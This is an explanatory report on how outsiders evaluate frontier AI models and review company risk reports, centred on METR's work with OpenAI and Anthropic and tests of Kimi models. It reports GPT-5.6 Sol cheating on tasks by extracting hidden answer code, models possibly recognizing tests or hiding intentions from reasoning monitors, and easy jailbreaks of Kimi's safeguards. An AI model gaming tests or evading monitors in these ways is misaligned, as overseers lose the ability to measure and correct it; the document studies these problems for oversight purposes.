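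## Can outsiders make up for a thin report by testing the model?

Outsiders can make up for some of what a thin report leaves out by testing the model. They can find out whether a low score came from a weak test and how easily people can get around the filters. For most leading models, they need the company's help to do this well. They can't learn from testing how the company trained the model, uses it internally or guards it against theft.

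### What each kind of access allows

Someone with an ordinary account can test only the released product, with its protections on. A dangerous answer is a real finding, but a tester who gets refusals learns little about what the model could do without those protections.

Even as evidence about the protections, a series of refusals is weaker than it looks. Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. A model that complies with 1% of such requests, independently each time, would still pass this test about one time in 20:

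0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, and an attacker will look for unusual requests that the tester didn't think of.

If the company provides a version of the model without filters or trained refusals, the tester can measure the model's ability directly. It also helps to see the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, which can show whether the model failed because it lacked the skill, refused, or deliberately held back.

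A tester who can retrain the model can look for abilities that safety training has hidden. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's protections. Some companies also let testers see how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. These probabilities can show directly that a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 1,000 tries, which would take thousands of tries to measure by sampling.

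The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. A tester with full access to them can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The tester can also study what happens inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A tester who can only query the model has to look for signs of flattery in its answers. Access to the internals also lets the tester check whether the model represents a user's politics at all, since it can't adapt its answers to them if it doesn't.

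Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. They add that even a tester who has the weights still has to get the training data, the methods and the results of the company's own tests from the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) values queries more, because the results show how the system would behave in practice and query access carries fewer risks. But it treats queries as the minimum an audit needs, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

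*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses these distinctions to define three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Queries, versions without refusals or filters, visible reasoning | Retraining on the tester's own data, word probabilities, responses of the filters | All internals, retraining towards any goal, full access to the filters |
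| Information | Outline of the training data, basic statements about internal tests, details of the protections | Description of the company's test methods, settings for the model and its tools | Full internal test reports, breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the release depends on the result |

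Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now with little security risk. They found no case of outside evaluators getting AL3 access to the internals of a model with private weights.

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes it as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

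### METR's evaluations before release

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had fairly good access by these standards. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning, a guide to its coding software and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) doesn't state how much time the evaluators had.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating:

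| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Seven months earlier, METR had estimated 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was imprecise but usable. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement.

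METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It also judged that the model was below "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model doesn't reach "High", the level below Critical. METR's verdict is compatible with that claim but doesn't test it.

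Two weeks before its GPT-5.6 summary, METR published one on Claude Mythos 5. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look quickly for an upper limit to the model's ability, and didn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also misread some subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR wrote that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

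METR had ten business days in September to test Claude Opus 5.5, half the time the EU code suggests. It ran five tasks through Anthropic's API, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Opus 5.5 was being developed. Testing the model can help answer the first question but hardly helps with the second, which is about what happened inside Anthropic.

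Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Those findings don't confirm that the model is below Anthropic's threshold. METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, and it didn't assess whether the model does what people intend.

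By then METR was relying heavily on what companies told it. Three weeks earlier, its main evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 was 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and what it already knew about earlier models. It supplemented this with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models, not just unreleased ones, are getting harder to measure.

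An evaluator in this position is more like a reader of a safety report than the word "testing" suggests. METR can ask follow-up questions and compare the company's scores with its own, which a reader can't. But if the company's benchmarks are flawed, METR's verdict may be wrong as a result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model anyone can test

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to publish the weights by November 4. Most of the announcement is about performance, such as a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it a launch post rather than a technical report. Customers could query the model and repeat some of the tests before the weights were out, so Maier slightly overstates the problem when he writes that nobody outside the company could check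 the numbers until then.

Moonshot did include an unusually frank section on hacking. The company had reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Readers can't tell from that alone how much of the ability was left.

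Government tests help show whether outsiders can make up for a thin report. In July, British and American government institutes had the previous model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In December, the UK institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that the new model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. The July and December tests used different networks, so the scores can't show exactly how much Kimi improved.

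Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi as Moonshot had released it. Ordinary users can't disable the safeguards on Mythos 5. The institute didn't need to disable any on Kimi because it didn't refuse any of the tasks. A successful attack cost about $42.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but that its safeguards were easy to get around. The UK institute gave it hacking tasks on a simulated network. These probably look more like ordinary security work than a direct request for help with an attack does. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have a poor idea of how the model behaves.

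Small groups can test such models too. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared the earlier model on Moonshot's own service with the official weights running on another company's computers. Only the first setup had reasoning and a filter switched on, so a difference between the two could come from either or both. But anyone who doubts the result can get the same weights and change one thing at a time. METR has also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement.

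Outside tests made up for much of what Moonshot's announcement left out about hacking, but too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. The UK institute's results appeared 34 days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. As the institute points out, people can remove the safeguards from a model like this, so tests of its refusals matter less than tests of its abilities.

### The legal position of testers

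Invited testers usually work under a contract. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential information, and it reports that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final version.

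Researchers who test a product without an invitation may break the company's terms of use, because checking whether the protections work means making harmful requests and trying to get around the filters. The company could close their accounts, and some may fear a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing a practice from software security, where many companies invite outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay for the reports. AI companies would run similar programmes covering a wide range of flaws, with a "safe harbor" from legal action for researchers who follow agreed rules. The paper also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for passing reports on to others who may be affected, since the same trick often works on several companies' models.

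A safe harbor would make testing the public product safer for researchers, but it wouldn't give them more time before release or a version without filters. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers need a safe harbor less because they have no account to lose.

### When the model knows it is being tested

More access doesn't help much if the model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found far fewer mentions of being tested in the model's output than in GPT-5.5's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may detect tests less often, or it may detect them without writing so. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in the same model, along with reasoning about the test environment, which makes the first explanation less likely.

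Visible reasoning is the main way to tell these explanations apart, and it is becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

Visible reasoning is also trustworthy only if the company hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look good. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding such training. A tester can't easily confirm from the model's answers that a company has avoided it, because a model trained to hide its intentions could write the same reasoning as a model with nothing to hide.

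METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether a model has really improved or has learned to avoid detection, since finding out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

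### What no test of a released model can show

Outsiders also learn little from testing a released model about stronger models the company hasn't released. They can't learn what the company's staff let their AI agents do, or whether those agents have caused trouble. They can attack the filters on the public product, but querying it won't show them whether a thief could copy the weights, or how carefully the company vets the people who get a version with looser filters.

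Even testers with early access may not see the model the public gets. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably in the 20 business days before release, so a longer test, though more thorough, may cover an outdated version.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that testing a model leaves a lot unanswered. In September 2026, METR tested a version it later called "Model 3 Early". Based on those tests and some information from Anthropic, METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. To understand more broadly how far Anthropic has automated its research, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more information from inside the company.

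## Do reviewers who see private evidence reach different verdicts?

Reviewers who saw private evidence have mostly agreed with the company about how much risk its models pose. They have been less satisfied with the company's argument for that conclusion, and in one case they doubted that the company was still below its own warning threshold. The best evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. These reviews come closest to testing how much a public report leaves out, because METR could compare Anthropic's public argument with some of the material behind it.

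| METR's review | Private material METR saw | Left out of the public report | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Some technical details of training and of how the models differ | Low | A model could hide bad intentions without writing about them |
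| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Low | The model may have recognized the tests of its behaviour |
| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Details of the survey, internal tests and monitoring | Very low | The report's evidence doesn't establish this |
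| November 5, 2026: automated research by models up to July 15 | Full report and extensive internal data | Anthropic's fuller estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, among other things | Low | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

On October 20, 2026, METR published a lighter review of the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what people intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could read what the public version left out, but had no other internal evidence to check it against. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could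 be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. METR had raised that concern about Anthropic's first report, a year earlier.

### A question that changed the first report

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered nine ways an AI model could commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that it takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Examples include poisoning the training data of its successors and planting hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at long tasks to carry out such sabotage, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

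For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took about ten weeks, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist asking the company to confirm the assumptions its judgement would depend on. METR had done the same with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. If it had, reasoning without such content would be much weaker evidence of good intentions.

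Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had tried to mislead METR, since it found the contrary evidence itself. But a reader of the uncorrected report could not have known that anything was wrong.

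The answer also affected METR's main criticism. Anthropic reasoned that a model with bad intentions would have to plan its deception, and that some of the planning would show up in what it wrote. METR thought a model might learn to hide its goals almost by instinct, without planning in writing, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. It might also recognize a test without writing that it had. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

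Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the argument. METR found that they were small and clearly marked, and that they were justified because the missing details could help people misuse the models or help Anthropic's competitors. According to Anthropic (2025), METR and many of the company's technical staff could read all the redacted text.

Only two of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better training methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had withheld. A public reader could therefore follow most of the argument about Opus 4, but had to rely partly on METR's word that it also applied to Opus 4.1. METR relied on Anthropic for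 the computing estimate, which it couldn't directly verify.

METR tried to check some of Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is a very small check on a company of that size.

### The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the March 3 version, and promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. That was a useful precaution, because a reviewer's endorsement is worth little if the company has since changed the document.

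METR again agreed that the risk was low, but it was still concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognized the tests Anthropic used to look for bad behaviour, and that some misbehaviour could have gone undetected. Access to the five redacted passages couldn't resolve this concern, because if a model behaves well since it knows it is being tested, Anthropic's internal records of the test will look reassuring too.

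### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covers the risk that AI takes over researchers' work and drives very fast progress in a hazardous field. Anthropic focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating it. It therefore concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

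Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is not very low.

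Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it would not have found out if someone had misread the question in the other direction.

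One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. In its summary of the original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had told it in private correspondence. The system card for Opus 4.6 had mentioned the five initial answers, so a careful reader could have doubted the survey but couldn't have corrected the count.

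The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem and was more concerned that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work, which it had learned from its own trials with software developers. People are probably even worse at guessing what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools.

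METR also found two gaps in the argument that even a perfect survey would not have closed. The first is that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. The second is that Anthropic gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought the assumption was probably right.

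The private evidence made METR somewhat less worried, but didn't convince it that the risk was very low. Anthropic shared benchmark results, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. Evidence from outside the report did convince METR: its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of use without anyone credibly reporting that the model had automated a dangerous field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

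Because Anthropic agreed to correct the survey result, METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on April 27 and one that took the expected changes into account. In the updated review, METR dropped one significant criticism and one minor one because of the corrected count. It kept the other significant criticisms because describing the survey more accurately didn't make the survey more informative.

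### Why a true conclusion isn't enough

A report is adequate if its evidence gives a careful reader good reason to believe its conclusion, so a report can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true. One way to check is to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the conclusion had been false. Anthropic's survey fails this check because staff who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have given the same answer as staff who thought the chance was 45%.

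The difference matters most at release. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR could not yet point to months of uneventful public use. Anyone judging the model then had to rely mainly on Anthropic's argument, which didn't support the conclusion. If the conclusion had been wrong, the later evidence might have been harm caused by the model.

Later evidence about one model also does little to help reviewers judge the next. Neither the February report nor METR's review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A reviewer would have needed either a better argument or another few months of experience to judge that model. Public experience can't help reviewers judge a model that a company uses only internally.

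An adequate report can also reach a false conclusion, because a company might run good tests, describe them honestly, and still be unlucky. Readers could then work out which test had failed and why. When a poorly supported conclusion turns out to be right, nobody learns whether the company's method works, and the company may use it again on a dangerous model.

METR suggested improvements that would take little effort. Anthropic could offer staff an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let them enter any percentage. It could survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and state how much experience each person had with the model. METR also suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient.

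### Had AI doubled the pace of progress?

By August 2026 Anthropic was addressing the gap that METR had pointed out in May by reporting how much AI was speeding up its research. The exact figure mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work and considers AI a plausible cause of the increase.

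*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the speed-up differently in the public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable gain in speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

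METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An invented margin of error shows why. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors follow a normal curve. The chance that the true figure is above two is then:

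P(Z > (2 − 1.97) / 0.3) = P(Z > 0.1) ≈ 0.46

That is nearly an even chance. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower this figure. If the best estimate were 1.8, with the same margin, the chance would still be about 25%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could accurately describe Anthropic's best guess in both cases, but it doesn't tell readers that the company might already be past the threshold.

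Press coverage repeated the public version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. It also mentioned growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems, so Anthropic had not presented its overall assessment as certain. But readers were not told about the uncertainty in the speedup figure, the number that determined whether the company had reached its threshold.

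After reading the private report and other internal data, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. If the models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to examine the risk more closely.

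This is the clearest case in which private evidence supported a different verdict from the public text, but the wording of one sentence doesn't explain all of the difference. METR had access from August 12 to October 29 as part of a larger study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and it could not publish most of the study's key evidence. METR therefore knew much more than someone who had read only the private report, and some of what it knew came from the months after the report. That probably made it easier to judge where Anthropic had stood in July.

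### Anthropic's response

Anthropic didn't dispute METR's overall assessment. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models.

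Anthropic went from "not yet" to having met the threshold in about three months. The August statement wasn't necessarily wrong, because Anthropic's models may have improved a good deal in that time and the threshold counts expected as well as observed progress. But someone who had read the private wording in August would have been much less surprised in November.

Anthropic had also revised earlier reports in response to METR. The first version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the totals suggest. Anthropic said its changes to the report METR reviewed clarified the situation and did not add protections.

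These revisions make it harder to measure how much the public reports leave out, because METR persuaded Anthropic to fix some of the pilot report's faults before the public could read it. A report that no outsider had seen before publication would probably match the private evidence less closely.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

All of these reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to give METR access. Companies with more to hide are less likely to do so, so the small differences found at Anthropic are weak evidence of what a private review would find elsewhere. At a company that publishes much less than Anthropic, a private review could also reveal more that outsiders didn't know.

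The reviews also come from one organization, METR, though not always from the same people. METR is particularly interested in AI that automates research or escapes control, and it didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. A few of its staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts of the pilot report before the official review began.

METR's access varied so much that its verdicts are hard to compare. It had one document for the October 20 review and more than two months of access to internal data for the November 5 review. If METR worried more about one part of the August report than another, the cause could be the subject or the amount of evidence it saw.

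Anthropic could have stopped publication of at least two of the reviews, those of May and October 20, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing in either. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions. Even an unused veto could make a reviewer more cautious, though METR called the February evidence inadequate, which suggests that it wasn't very cautious in May. Anthropic also let METR disclose throughout that it was working on the May review, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

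The terms had improved by November 5. Anthropic could still remove non-public information from METR's text, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

A better experiment would have one group of reviewers judge the public report and another judge the full evidence, with no contact between the groups. METR came closest to this in May, when it stated what it would probably have concluded from Anthropic's original report alone. Otherwise, readers have to guess which of METR's criticisms needed private access. Some clearly didn't, such as the criticism that the February argument ignored the possibility of rapid progress without full automation.

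Public readers can also reach a similar overall view, but they have to assume that Anthropic has not left out the worst evidence, which METR could partly check. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic's omissions have been fairly modest so far: a missing survey answer, an underestimate of training pressure, and an estimate that was much closer to two than readers could tell.

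METR may not keep agreeing about the overall risk as models improve. In 2025, it could set aside its doubts about hidden intentions partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much with any it had. In May 2026, it could point to months of public use. A reviewer of a much more capable model that the company keeps for internal use would have neither reassurance and would depend much more on the quality of the company's evidence.

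## Can the public rely on a review whose evidence is redacted?

Readers of a redacted review can learn what an outsider concluded, but they can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The clearest example is METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

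The public still learned something new from the study. Details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies that make it (Associated Press, *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### Eleven weeks of access

METR had access from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. They also examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use inside the company.

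Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's scores for them, so the study was closer to an audit of records than to a test of the models.

Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Readers know this because METR disclosed it, but they don't know what METR would have concluded.

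### Around twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew before:

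| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so someone with only the benchmark analysis can't rule out that progress has barely sped up. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

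METR also estimated that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If progress is running at twice the old rate, it would run at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. If AI's share were 50%, that figure would be 1.5 times. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the most important.

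People were still directing the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and the experiment may fail.

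### What Anthropic removed

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main withheld items, and the table below compares them with what readers can see.

| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster is progress? | AECI scores and METR's analysis of them | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
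| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | METR's estimate, staff polls and some comments from interviews | The main reasons for the estimate |
| Will it continue? | A general account of what AI can't yet do alone | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same amount of computing power. A competitor would like to know how fast Anthropic is making this progress, and so would anyone trying to predict how soon AI could become dangerous.

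Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different figure, and readers who can't see that evidence can't tell how different it would have been.

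Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified METR's finding for the public, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the estimate's range and applied an estimate about well-specified tasks to AI development as a whole.

### What outsiders could work out beforehand

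Before November, outsiders had to rely mostly on the scores of released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace.

A one-time jump and a lasting speed-up can look the same at first. If an index that normally rises ten points a year rises 20, the company may have doubled its pace, or it may have gained ten extra points once, for example by training a much larger model. Only the scores of later models can show which happened, and Anthropic had some that were unreleased. METR dated each of these by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put them on the same timeline as the released models. The unreleased models' scores made a lasting speed-up look more likely. According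 to Mowshowitz, they also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9.

The data on unreleased models changed the number only slightly, but they mattered because they weakened the main alternative explanation, which no amount of testing on the public models could have done.

Several outside researchers had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that the result surprised so many people, including METR's own team, since about six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

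Another early estimate came from inside METR but used public evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

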